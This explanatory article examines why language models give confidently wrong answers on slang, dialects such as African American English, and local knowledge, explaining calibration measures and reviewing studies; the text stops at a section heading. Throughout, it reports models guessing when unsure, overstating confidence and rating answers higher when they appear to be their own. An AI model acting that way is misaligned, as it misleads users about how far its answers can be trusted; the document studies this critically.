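# Confident wrong answers from language models on unfamiliar slang, dialects and cultural contexts

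## What counts as a confident wrong answer, and how confidence is scored

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text and write by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They tend to do best on the language and subjects most common in that text, and worse on slang, regional and ethnic dialects, and knowledge that mostly stays inside one community. A wrong answer about these can read exactly like a right one, and an outsider has little to check it against.

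In gay and bisexual male communities, a "bear" is a member of a subculture at ease with natural masculinity and natural bodies. Denitto and Savoldi (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, gave models the word alone, without a surrounding sentence or any hint that the question was about slang. The models tended to define the everyday word as if it had no other sense. The prompt discouraged listing several meanings, and many people would answer the same way. But someone who has just seen the word in a friend's message gets a definition with no sign that another sense exists.

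It is harder to say whether this was a *confident* wrong answer, because Denitto and Savoldi compared the definitions with reference definitions and did not measure how sure the models were. People often merge two claims. The first is that models are less accurate on unfamiliar language, and the second is that their confidence does not drop when their accuracy does. Confidence here means any number or wording that indicates how likely an answer is to be right.

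### Dialect, slang and local knowledge

A dialect is a variety of a language with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and usage, tied to a region or community. The standard variety, such as Standard American English, is the one that schools teach and most published text uses. A dialect is not faulty standard speech. In African American English (AAE), which many Black Americans use, "He be driving" means that he drives habitually. Standard American English uses an adverb to express this.

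Very little AAE seems to reach the models. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, ran an automatic classifier over 12 open collections of training text. In all but one, a collection of strictly educational material, it labelled between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents as AAE. These figures are probably too high, because three AAE speakers who read a sample of the texts labelled AAE in one collection found recognizable AAE in fewer than half. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The figures could also be too low, since the classifier was trained on tweets and may miss AAE in other kinds of writing. Developers then clean their data with filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested were more likely to discard AAE than the mainstream English of white Americans. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots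 for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes a broader version of this problem, in which filters disproportionately flag text by or about minorities as harmful.

Slang is informal words and senses that belong to a group or period and often change fast. A slang word can be missing from a model's training text because it is too new. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) dated 4,271 new Korean words and compared each date with the models' training cutoffs, when their training text ends. Given only the word, commercial models defined 34.7% of the words older than their cutoff and 11.1% of the later ones. Five models they followed year by year defined only 13–30% of the words from the cutoff year itself, presumably because people had not yet written much about those words.

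"Bear" has the opposite problem. The word is common, but its slang sense is rare. Denitto and Savoldi collected 3,184 sentences containing queer terms from Urban Dictionary, a user-written slang dictionary, and discarded 1,833 of them because the term meant something else there. If the slang sense is in the minority even in a slang dictionary, it must be much rarer in ordinary web text.

Local knowledge covers facts, customs and references that are widely known in one community and little written about outside it. Some places are written about far more than others. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training data of an open model, OLMo-2-13B. A few, such as the United States and France, come up constantly, while most are mentioned rarely. According to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in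 Large Language Models* (2026), models recall events and concepts from the Global North accurately but omit or make up similar ones from under-represented regions.

Still, someone who picks a local topic because it feels obscure may be picking one the model knows well. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on questions about all 54 African countries. The best model correctly answered 96% of the culture questions and 98% of the politics questions, but 26% of those on official statistics.

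Unfamiliar material is technically called out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike most of the data a model was trained or tuned on. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of closed models, so they usually have to infer whether material is out-of-distribution. Denitto and Savoldi tried to check with a quiz in which the model had to pick an original test sentence from among reworded copies. The results suggested that 57–62% of the sentences were in Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data and that none were in Qwen3 32B's. The two models scored about equally well on the definitions, so having been trained on a sentence is evidently not the same as being able to explain its slang.

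### Right, wrong and sure, wrong but hedged, abstained

*SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, includes the example sentence "I went to a bear bar yesterday, and had a lot of fun!" A model asked what sort of bar this is can give four kinds of answer. The replies below are invented.

| Outcome | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Right | A bar popular with bears, a subculture of gay and bisexual men. |
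| Wrong and sure | A bar decorated with bears and hunting trophies. |
| Wrong but hedged | It might be a bar with a bear theme, but I'm not certain. |
| Abstained | I don't know this expression. Where did you come across it? |

An answer can sound sure without a word like "definitely". In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and sorted the answers by their wording. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge such as "I think" or "might", but only 2.1% were openly assertive. The other unhedged answers fell into a middle category of plain statements, which also included answers with words like "likely" and "generally". Some readers would count "likely" as a hedge, so 75.3% is perhaps a little high as a measure of answers that sound sure.

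Accuracy alone hides the difference between guessing and declining. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, sort answers into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a), and define a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get fully right. GPT-5 and Grok 4, both leading models in 2025, each got 39% of the questions right, so they would have tied on a leaderboard that ranks models only by accuracy. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%.

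Not every study keeps the four outcomes separate. Kim and colleagues count abstentions as wrong, as do Afolabi and colleagues. Denitto and Savoldi's "incorrect" label includes failing to define the term. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, marks a false answer as incorrect even if it is hedged, and the grading instructions in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) likewise treat a hedged candidate as an answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses "hedging rate" to mean the share of questions not attempted. None of these rules is unreasonable, but error rates scored under different rules aren't directly comparable, so it helps to check the grading rule before quoting a number.

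Sadi and colleagues found that their two raters, who agreed closely with each other, had marked many pure requests for clarification as wrong answers. An audit reclassified 247 replies as abstentions. Replies that abstain can also mislead. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks models about concepts that do not exist, includes a close reading of 64 abstentions, 11 of which went on to make false claims about something related.

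Many widely used tests reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR among the popular benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know".

A fifth kind of failure does not fit the table because it has no correct answer to check against. For example, a model might read two job applications with the same content, one in AAE and one in Standard American English, and rate the first writer as less capable. There is no reference answer for how capable the writer is, so the evidence of bias is the difference between the two ratings. Sadi and colleagues ran a small test of this type on gender, asking models to fill the blank in sentences such as "After the shift, the nurse said ___ was tired." Neither "he" nor "she" is correct, so they compared the models' choices with an even split and found that the choices followed occupational stereotypes whenever a model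 chose a gendered pronoun. Deas and colleagues point to earlier work on stereotyping of AAE speakers. A model may express such judgements in an assured tone, but the measures described below cannot score them because they all depend on knowing which answers were right.

### Ways to read a model's confidence

The most direct signal is token probability. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) turns these into a single number for an answer of m tokens by taking their geometric mean:

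confidence = exp( (1/m) × Σ ln pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability of token i given everything before it. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give about 0.71. The trouble is that this number mixes doubt about the fact with doubt about the phrasing. There are dozens of fair ways to define "bear", and each may get a modest probability even when they all mean the same thing.

Token probabilities are also getting harder to obtain. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that recent closed models increasingly restrict access to them, and *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reports that requesting them from Astra, a leading model, returns an error. Sadi and colleagues couldn't get them from open-weight models either, because the cloud service they used returned the field empty on every call. Evidence based on token probabilities will therefore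 skew towards older models and ones that researchers run themselves.

Verbalized confidence avoids the problem because the researcher asks the model to state a number, such as "90%". Chhikara gives the example of a model that said, with 93% confidence, that Geoffrey Hinton won the 2010 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, which actually went to Michio Sugeno. With small models, the stated number may give almost no indication of whether the answer is right. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that were asked plainly for a percentage gave a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong.

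A third method has the model grade itself. The researcher shows it the question and its own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability of the token "True". *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) notes that this probability has to be summed over variants such as "TRUE" and "True" with a space in front. The result looks like a stated opinion but is a token probability, so this method needs the same access to token probabilities.

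A researcher can also ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence score. If 7 of 10 answers agree, confidence is 0.7. This requires no special access to the model, only a way of deciding when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. The score measures only how consistent the answers are, which is a particular problem for slang. A model that gives the everyday sense of "bear" in all ten answers gets a confidence of 1.0, even when the question uses the slang sense.

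The fifth signal is the hedging words, such as "probably" and "I'm not sure", that a model produces unprompted. It is the only one of the five that ordinary users see without any effort. They can ask for a percentage or repeat the question in a fresh chat, though most probably don't, and an ordinary chat window doesn't show token probabilities or the True/False estimate. A model's token probabilities could therefore fall on dialect questions, as they should, while its replies are worded as confidently as ever. We can't assume that a finding about one signal holds for the others without testing it.

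### Calibration, ECE and AUROC

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A model is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

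ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. A score of 0 is perfect.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. Sixty have a confidence of 0.95, and 30 of those are right. The other 40 have a confidence of 0.65, and 26 are right. In the first group accuracy is 0.50 and the gap is 0.45. In the second, accuracy is 26/40 = 0.65 and there is no gap. So

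ECE = 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.27

Average confidence is 0.83 and overall accuracy is 0.56, so overconfidence is also 0.27. It equals the ECE here because neither group is underconfident. If one group had been overconfident and the other underconfident, the errors would have partly cancelled in the overconfidence figure but not in the ECE. ECE is also an average, so it can be low across all users but high for speakers of a single dialect.

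AUROC asks a different question, whether confidence separates the right answers from the wrong ones. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(right > wrong) + ½ × P(right = wrong)

An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means that confidence ranks them no better than chance. The 100 answers above contain 56 right and 44 wrong ones, which makes 56 × 44 = 2,464 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 30 × 14 = 420 of them, and 30 × 30 + 26 × 14 = 1,264 are ties, which count as half. AUROC is therefore (420 + 632) / 2,464, or about 0.43, which is worse than chance. The model's answers were right more often at 0.65 confidence than at 0.95, so a user who trusted the more confident answers over the others would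 have been misled.

A good ECE doesn't guarantee a good AUROC, or the reverse. If all 100 answers had a confidence of 0.56, the same as the accuracy, ECE would be a perfect 0, but AUROC would be only 0.5 because every pair would be tied. A user would learn that the model is right a little over half the time, but not which answers are more likely to be right. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 100,000 questions and ten answers to each, and the estimator that always reported the average accuracy scored an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50. Conversely, if all 56 right answers had a confidence of 0.99 and all 44 wrong ones had 0.90, AUROC would be a perfect 1, but ECE would be about 0.4.

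AUROC also has the advantage of working on rough scales. Sadi and colleagues applied it to their three levels of wording and got 0.56. The models hedged more often when wrong (24.7% of answers) than when right (11.1%), but far too rarely for hedging to be much use as a warning.

### What a study has to measure

To show that unfamiliar material makes a model confidently wrong, a study needs to measure accuracy and confidence on both unfamiliar material and familiar material of similar difficulty. Suppose a model gets 80% of familiar questions right with an average confidence of 0.85, and 50% of unfamiliar ones right with an average confidence of 0.84. Its accuracy falls by 30 points while its confidence barely changes. If its confidence had fallen to 0.55, the model would still be worse on the unfamiliar questions, but its confidence would roughly match its accuracy. If it also got only 50%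 of the familiar questions right, with the same confidence of about 0.85, the problem would be general overconfidence, unrelated to dialect or slang.

The phrase "of similar difficulty" matters because difficulty alone can change calibration. Chhikara asked GPT-4o the same 4,326 questions in two formats. The model got 35% right with an ECE of 0.45 when given no answer options, and 73% right with an ECE of 0.037 when given four. A high ECE on a slang test might therefore mean only that the test was hard.

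Dialect comparisons are fairly easy to build because a researcher can write a matched pair, which is two prompts with the same content that differ only in dialect or language. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) used a separate model to check that such pairs keep their meaning. On a scale where unrelated texts averaged 0.41, sentences that a program had converted between Standard American English and five other varieties scored above 0.98, and tweets in AAE paired with human rewrites scored 0.92. The human rewrites match the originals less closely, so some of any gap they reveal could come from small changes in meaning.

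Slang and local knowledge are harder to match, since a fact about Lagos has no exact equivalent about London. Afolabi and colleagues came close by asking 100 statistical questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, each in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Yorùbá, Igbo and Hausa. In English, eight models averaged 49–50% on the British and American versions and 20% on the Nigerian one, so most of the deficit came from missing knowledge rather than the language of the question. The design is good for measuring wrong answers but not confidence, because the models were told to return only the answer, which left no room to hedge, and the study reports no confidence scores.

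The meaning of "similar difficulty" is debatable. If researchers match questions by how often the model gets them right, they remove the accuracy gap and can test separately whether confidence matches accuracy equally well on both kinds of question. If they match by content, or by how well people from each community do on their own questions, gaps in both accuracy and calibration can appear. The second approach seems closer to what users care about, though the first is easier to interpret.

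Sadi and colleagues measured errors, hedging and abstentions together, though on a different problem. They asked each question twice, once in full and once with a key reference removed, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Among attempted answers, the error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. The share of wrong answers with a hedge was 22.3% for the full questions and 27.3% for the stripped ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But the models also asked for clarification on 33.7% of the stripped questions, while they almost always answered the full ones. Without those abstentions, the models would seem not to notice the missing information, even though they flagged it about a third of the time. A study of dialect or slang that counts only attempted answers could make the same mistake.

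## Why confidence can fail on unfamiliar language

There are several reasons to expect that a model's confidence often won't fall along with its accuracy on dialect, slang or local knowledge. Some are simple arithmetic, some are supported by experiments, and some are guesses. Alternatively, models may be overconfident about hard questions of every kind, in which case dialect and culture may not need a separate explanation.

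### Averages can hide a group

Suppose a test has 900 questions in a standard variety and 100 in a dialect, and a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.80. It gets 738 of the standard questions right (0.82) and 62 of the dialect questions (0.62). Its overall accuracy is 0.80, the same as its confidence, so the ECE is 0. Yet the model is 18 points overconfident on the dialect questions and 2 points underconfident on the rest.

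The 18 points disappear because there are so few dialect questions. If a group makes up a share w of the test and the model is overconfident on it by g, the overall average still balances when the model is underconfident on everything else by

w × g / (1 − w)

If 10% of questions are in dialect and the model is overconfident by 18 percentage points on them, underconfidence of 0.1 × 18 / 0.9 = 2 points on the other questions cancels this out in the average. If only one question in 1,000 were in dialect, the model could get every one of them wrong at a confidence of 0.80, and underconfidence of 0.08 points on the other questions would cancel that out.

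A score that is calibrated on average can certainly hide a gap between groups, but this doesn't show that dialect speakers are the ones worse off. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives an example unrelated to dialect, in which a score that is calibrated on average could be overconfident about citations for theorems and underconfident about the capitals of US states.

The formal answer is called multicalibration. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, developed it for predictions about people, such as whether someone will repay a mortgage. Applied to a model's answers, it means choosing a collection of groups and requiring, for every group S and every confidence value v, that

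| accuracy(S, v) − v | ≤ α

where accuracy(S, v) is the share of right answers among those in group S with confidence v, and α is a small tolerance. In the example, a confidence of 0.82 on standard questions and 0.62 on dialect questions would satisfy this perfectly. The groups may overlap, so "questions in AAE", "medical questions" and "medical questions in AAE" can all be in the collection.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that such predictions exist and gave a method for learning them from labelled examples. The method repeatedly corrects the predictions where they are off for some group, and they proved that this need not make the predictions less accurate overall. But the proof has two conditions that matter for dialect and slang.

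The groups have to be reasonably large. The simplest bound in the paper on the number of labelled examples grows with 1/γ⁶, where γ is the smallest group's share of the data, so halving that share multiplies the bound by 64, though the paper also gives a better bound. Some rule also has to be able to identify the group from the input. "He be driving" contains a grammatical feature that a rule could detect. But if someone types "What is a bear?", a rule can't tell from the question alone whether they saw the word in a friend's message or are a child working on a school project.

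Confidence scores can be calibrated for a group and still be useless to the people in it. If 62% of a model's dialect answers are correct, giving each one a confidence of 0.62 is perfect calibration, but it doesn't show which answers are right. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues make the same point about loans, where a lender could assign everyone in a community the group's average chance of repaying. This is calibrated but hurts the members who would repay.

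### Calibration depends on who is asking

A calibration figure holds only for the mix of questions it was measured on. Suppose a school adopts the model from the example, and half of its pupils' questions are in the dialect. Accuracy falls to 0.72 while confidence stays at 0.80, so the model is 8 points overconfident. If all the questions were in the dialect, the same model would be 18 points overconfident.

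A confidence of 0.80 may also correspond to a different accuracy when the material is unlike the training data. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested classifiers, mostly of images, and found that calibration got worse as the test data moved further from the training data, even after a correction that had worked well on the original data.

There is a theoretical reason to expect a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant, to be well calibrated on familiar text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that this training penalizes the model more when it gives less probability to the text that actually comes next. If the model's higher probabilities were systematically too high or too low, rescaling them would reduce the penalty, so training should already have removed the error. This argument covers only a weak form of calibration, and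 it applies only to text drawn from the same source as the training data. It also concerns an average, which is little affected by text that makes up a tiny fraction of the training data. The paper lists prompts unlike the training data as a separate source of error.

More recently, Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models. Their question sets included SciQ, which covers school science, and PopQA, which has many questions about little-known people, places and works. Averaged over the models, verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.15 on SciQ and 0.61 on PopQA, while token probabilities had an ECE of 0.08 and 0.39. Platt scaling, a standard correction that stretches and shifts the scores to fit a set of training questions, still left an ECE of 0.28 on PopQA.

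Yet token probabilities were better at separating right from wrong answers on PopQA, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.68 on SciQ. So on obscure facts the probabilities were poorly calibrated but still useful for ranking answers. This fits the idea that calibration doesn't carry over to unfamiliar material, but the comparison doesn't isolate familiarity because the two datasets also differ in difficulty.

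### Training and grading can reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that models produce confident falsehoods because of how developers train and grade them. The argument has two parts.

The first is about base models, and it starts from the observation that writing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognizing one. A model can serve as a judge of validity: treat a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and as an error otherwise. The paper proves that

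error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

where the misclassification rate is how often this judge is wrong on an even mix of valid statements and errors, V and E are the numbers of possible valid statements and errors, and δ measures miscalibration. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so V/E is small. If δ is small too, a base model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones must produce false ones. For facts that follow no pattern, the paper derives a rule of thumb: the rate of false statements should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

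The paper doesn't discuss dialect, but its result suggests that dialect grammar should be easier for a model to learn than local facts. The AAE use of "be" for habits is a regular pattern, which a model can learn from enough examples. The name of a village festival mentioned on only one web page is more like a birthday, which a model can't infer from a pattern. Slang is probably closer to the festival name, since you can't work out what "bear" means in a bar from the word itself.

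The second part concerns what happens afterwards, when developers tune models and choose between versions by their test scores. Under right-or-wrong grading, an answer with a probability p of being right earns p points on average, and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing therefore wins however small p is. It would stop winning if a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, because then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0 only when p > t

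With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper reviews use right-or-wrong grading.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this second part on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. As a safeguard, they had each model answer every question twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. On 4,326 factual questions, the safeguard cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.28 when the scoring deducted a point for each wrong answer. The other three models showed the same pattern, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard for all four.

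The mathematics soundly proves that guessing is the best strategy on such tests, but it doesn't prove that the tests made models guess. OpenAI's own summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* includes the caveat that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues also tried stating the scoring in the prompt. When it was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four models, without the safeguard, scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. Either the models guessed out of habit despite a clear instruction, or they couldn't tell which answers were doubtful.

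The incentive argument applies to any subject, not just unfamiliar language. A model that guesses when unsure should guess about physics as readily as about slang. It would make more confident errors on slang only because it is unsure more often there.

Human ratings, like tests, can reward confidence. Developers tune models on these ratings, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured how the later training as a whole affects confidence by comparing the base and assistant versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The assistant versions were more accurate but much worse calibrated. With the usual chat format, their ECE based on token probabilities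 was 0.16 higher on average. It rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for the largest Llama model and from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smallest Gemma model.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then showed each model a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They placed the answer either in the model's own earlier turn or in the user's message. Models were more confident in the same answers when these appeared to be their own. The difference averaged 16 points for the True/False method, 18 for stated percentages and 27 for a scale from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points.

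In the multiple-choice test, the models had to rate all four options, including ones they would never have chosen, so these figures are better evidence about the effect of the slot than about ordinary answers. The bias also appeared on open-ended questions. None of this work tested dialect or slang, but it suggests that asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" about its definition of a slang term is a poor check.

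The incentive account can be the main explanation only if models have usable information about their own uncertainty that their replies leave out. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that they have such information, at least for larger models on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The same may not hold for questions about dialect or local facts.

### Filters remove the text that would help

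The filters that developers apply to training text discard a disproportionate amount of dialect, as Deas and colleagues found for AAE. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gururangan and colleagues (2022) similarly found that automatic quality filters were more likely to classify text in non-standard varieties as low quality.

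Filtering could reduce accuracy. If a slang sense appears five times in the raw text and only once after filtering, it becomes the kind of one-off fact that base models tend to get wrong. The effect on confidence is much less clear. A model trained on little text in a dialect might spread probability across more answers, so its confidence would fall along with its accuracy. Or filtering might remove the slang sense of a word and leave only the everyday one, which would make the model more confident.

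There is good evidence that filters discard dialect, but the idea that this causes overconfidence is only conjecture, because the studies by Deas and Gururangan examined the filters and did not measure the confidence of the resulting models. Testing the idea would require comparing the confidence of two models that differ only in whether their training text was filtered.

### Familiar words can hide an unfamiliar sense

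Straattaal, a Dutch urban variety studied by Oldenhof and colleagues, mixes in words from languages such as Sranan, which is spoken in Suriname. One of its words is *doekoe*, meaning money. If a model has rarely seen *doekoe*, the unusual string of letters can at least signal that the word is unfamiliar. "Bear" gives no such signal, because it is a common word with a well-known meaning and it fits the grammar of the sentence. A model that lacks the local sense may therefore have high token probabilities, give the same answer when asked repeatedly, and state high confidence.

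Models may react far less to missing information when the question doesn't show that anything is missing, which would explain why slang might be worse than other hard material. This hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested asked for clarification on about a third of questions with a missing reference, so models can react when the gap is visible in the question.

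*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports a loosely related result from a graduate economics exam. Adding a red herring to a problem hurt performance most on problems that the models had rated as easy. Their difficulty ratings identified the very hardest problems but otherwise barely tracked how often the models succeeded. The everyday sense of "bear" is a bit like a red herring in a question that looks easy. However, part of the exam result could arise because a red herring can't lower performance on a problem that the model never solves anyway.

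It is also debatable whether such an answer is always an error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a user who asks about phones and gets an answer about cellphones when they meant landlines. The paper's theory leaves such cases out because the prompt and the answer don't contain enough information to judge them. Many slang questions have the same problem, such as a question about the word "bear" on its own. But "I went to a bear bar yesterday" gives enough context to rule out the everyday reading.

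### Confidence can track the question and ignore the answer

A confidence estimator can also score well without taking the answer into account. Xia and colleagues simulated questions with difficulties spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the probability of a right answer to a question of difficulty d is 1 − d. They then tested an estimator that reports 1 − d whether the answer is right or wrong. Its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83.

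The AUROC follows from the set-up. Right answers come mostly from easy questions, so the density of their confidence scores c is 2c, while the density for wrong answers is 2(1 − c). The chance that a random right answer has the higher score is

∫₀¹ 2c × (2c − c²) dc = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6

or about 0.83. All of this comes from comparing answers to different questions. When the model gives ten different answers to the same question, the estimator gives them all the same score, right or wrong. In the example of the bear bar, "a bar popular with a gay subculture" and "a bar decorated with hunting trophies" would get equal confidence.

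Real methods shared this weakness to some degree. Xia and colleagues tested them with three extra measures, each scored from 0 to 1. Robustness is high if confidence stays the same when the instructions are reworded, and stability is high if it stays the same when the answer is reworded. Sensitivity is high if confidence changes when the answer's meaning changes. On SciQ and PopQA, robustness and stability were between 0.89 and 1.00 for every method, but sensitivity was never above 0.25. For verbalized confidence, sensitivity was 0.03 and 0.07, so a change in meaning moved the stated confidence by only about 3 to 7 points more than a rewording did.

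P(IK), a method that predicts whether the model knows the answer, had the lowest sensitivity, at 0.00, as expected for a method that uses only the question. It still ranked best on average across all the measures, though no method was best on every one. Larger models did slightly better.

These tests used factual questions in English. The researchers reworded the instructions but not the questions, so the high robustness scores don't show that confidence would stay the same if a question were asked in a dialect. The researchers also left out methods that measure agreement between repeated answers, because the new measures depend on repeated answers too.

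For slang, this kind of score may fail because it may depend on recognizing which *questions* are hard. "Bear" looks easy, so a confidence score that mostly reflects how the question looks would be high for both senses of the word. A good AUROC on a general test would not reveal this problem.

### Perhaps the questions are just hard

People tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), whose main analyses were preregistered, found the same pattern in 11 models. Across six sets of questions, the models' average stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where their accuracy was 59%. On science questions and reading comprehension, where they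 did well, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

Because tests differ from one another in more than difficulty, the researchers built one that varied mainly in difficulty. Given a person's sex and current age, the model guesses their age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the correct probability. The models' average confidence was 34.2% for guesses within 1 year, when the correct figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for guesses within 20 years, when it was 92.0%.

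The usual explanation is statistical. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will respond to difficulty too weakly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that

confidence = 0.4 + 0.5 × accuracy

In the test with 900 standard and 100 dialect questions, the formula gives a confidence of 0.81 at an accuracy of 0.82, which is about right. At an accuracy of 0.62, it gives 0.71, which is 9 points too high. The formula doesn't refer to dialect, so physics questions with an accuracy of 0.62 would give the same result.

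The hard-easy effect is a serious rival explanation, because almost everything in the literature on dialect, slang and local knowledge involves lower accuracy. It can also combine with the other explanations. For example, filters could reduce a model's accuracy on dialect, and the hard-easy effect could then make the model overconfident.

This explanation may be incomplete, partly because the effect varies a lot between models. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence rose with difficulty in the life-expectancy test. A value of 1 means roughly that confidence does not change with difficulty, and 0 means that it adjusts fully. The average was 0.73 for ordinary chat models but only 0.17 for the five marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Most leading models now do this, so the effect may have weakened.

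Difficulty in the life-expectancy test is plain from the question, because anyone can see that a 1-year margin is harder to hit than a 20-year one. A familiar word used in an unfamiliar sense may offer no such clue. A reasoning model could adjust well to difficulty it can detect and still be overconfident about an unfamiliar sense of "bear". The study also can't show how often models express doubt in words, because the researchers discarded 54 replies such as "maybe" and "I'm not sure", which they had no agreed way to score.

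### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Averages hide groups | Overall calibration can look good while separate figures for each dialect do not. | None is possible for the arithmetic, but a given model may be equally well calibrated for every group. |
| Calibration depends on who is asking | A score calibrated on one mix of questions becomes too high as the share of dialect grows. | Calibration stays the same in a community with many more dialect speakers. |
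| Training and grading reward guessing | Models guess on all kinds of material, even when other signals, such as token probabilities, show doubt. | Models abstain readily on hard standard questions but not on dialect ones. |
| Filters remove dialect | A model trained on unfiltered text is better calibrated on dialect. | Two models that differ only in filtering are equally overconfident. |
| Familiar words hide unfamiliar senses | Wrong answers get more confidence when the word is common than when it looks new. | Confidence is equal for both kinds of word at equal accuracy. |
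| The questions are just hard | Dialect and standard questions with equal accuracy show equal overconfidence. | A gap remains after matching for accuracy. |

The explanations in the last two rows make conflicting predictions. Suppose a model answers a set of slang questions and a set of ordinary questions with equal accuracy. The hard-easy account predicts the same average confidence on both sets, while the familiar-word hypothesis predicts higher confidence on the slang, but only where the slang uses everyday words. A test that mixed slang that uses everyday words, like "bear", with slang that doesn't, like *doekoe*, could miss the difference.

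## Experiments that put the same content in two dialects

Asking a model the same question in two dialects is the most direct way to test whether dialect itself causes wrong answers. Both versions require the same facts, so if the model gets only the standard version right, missing knowledge is unlikely to be the reason. However, most of the studies below did not record confidence, so they can't show whether confidence falls along with accuracy.

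Coggins, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *That Ain’t Right*, asked models what, besides drought, is pushing the Amazon rainforest towards a tipping point. The main clause looked like this in the three varieties they used:

| Variety | Wording |
|---|---|
| Standard American English | what is one other factor that is pushing the Amazon rainforest … |
| AAE | what else pushin' the Amazon rainforest … |
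| West African Pidgin English | wetin na one other factor dat na pushin' di amazon rainforest … |

An estimated 140 million people speak West African Pidgin English, and many linguists class it as a language in its own right.

The three versions differ slightly in meaning. The standard question asks for one factor, while "What else" leaves the number open. The Pidgin version also looks like a word-for-word conversion, since Nigerian Pidgin normally marks an ongoing action with "dey", as in "dey push". If a model answers it wrongly, the cause might be the unnatural wording or the dialect itself.

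### Making the dialect version

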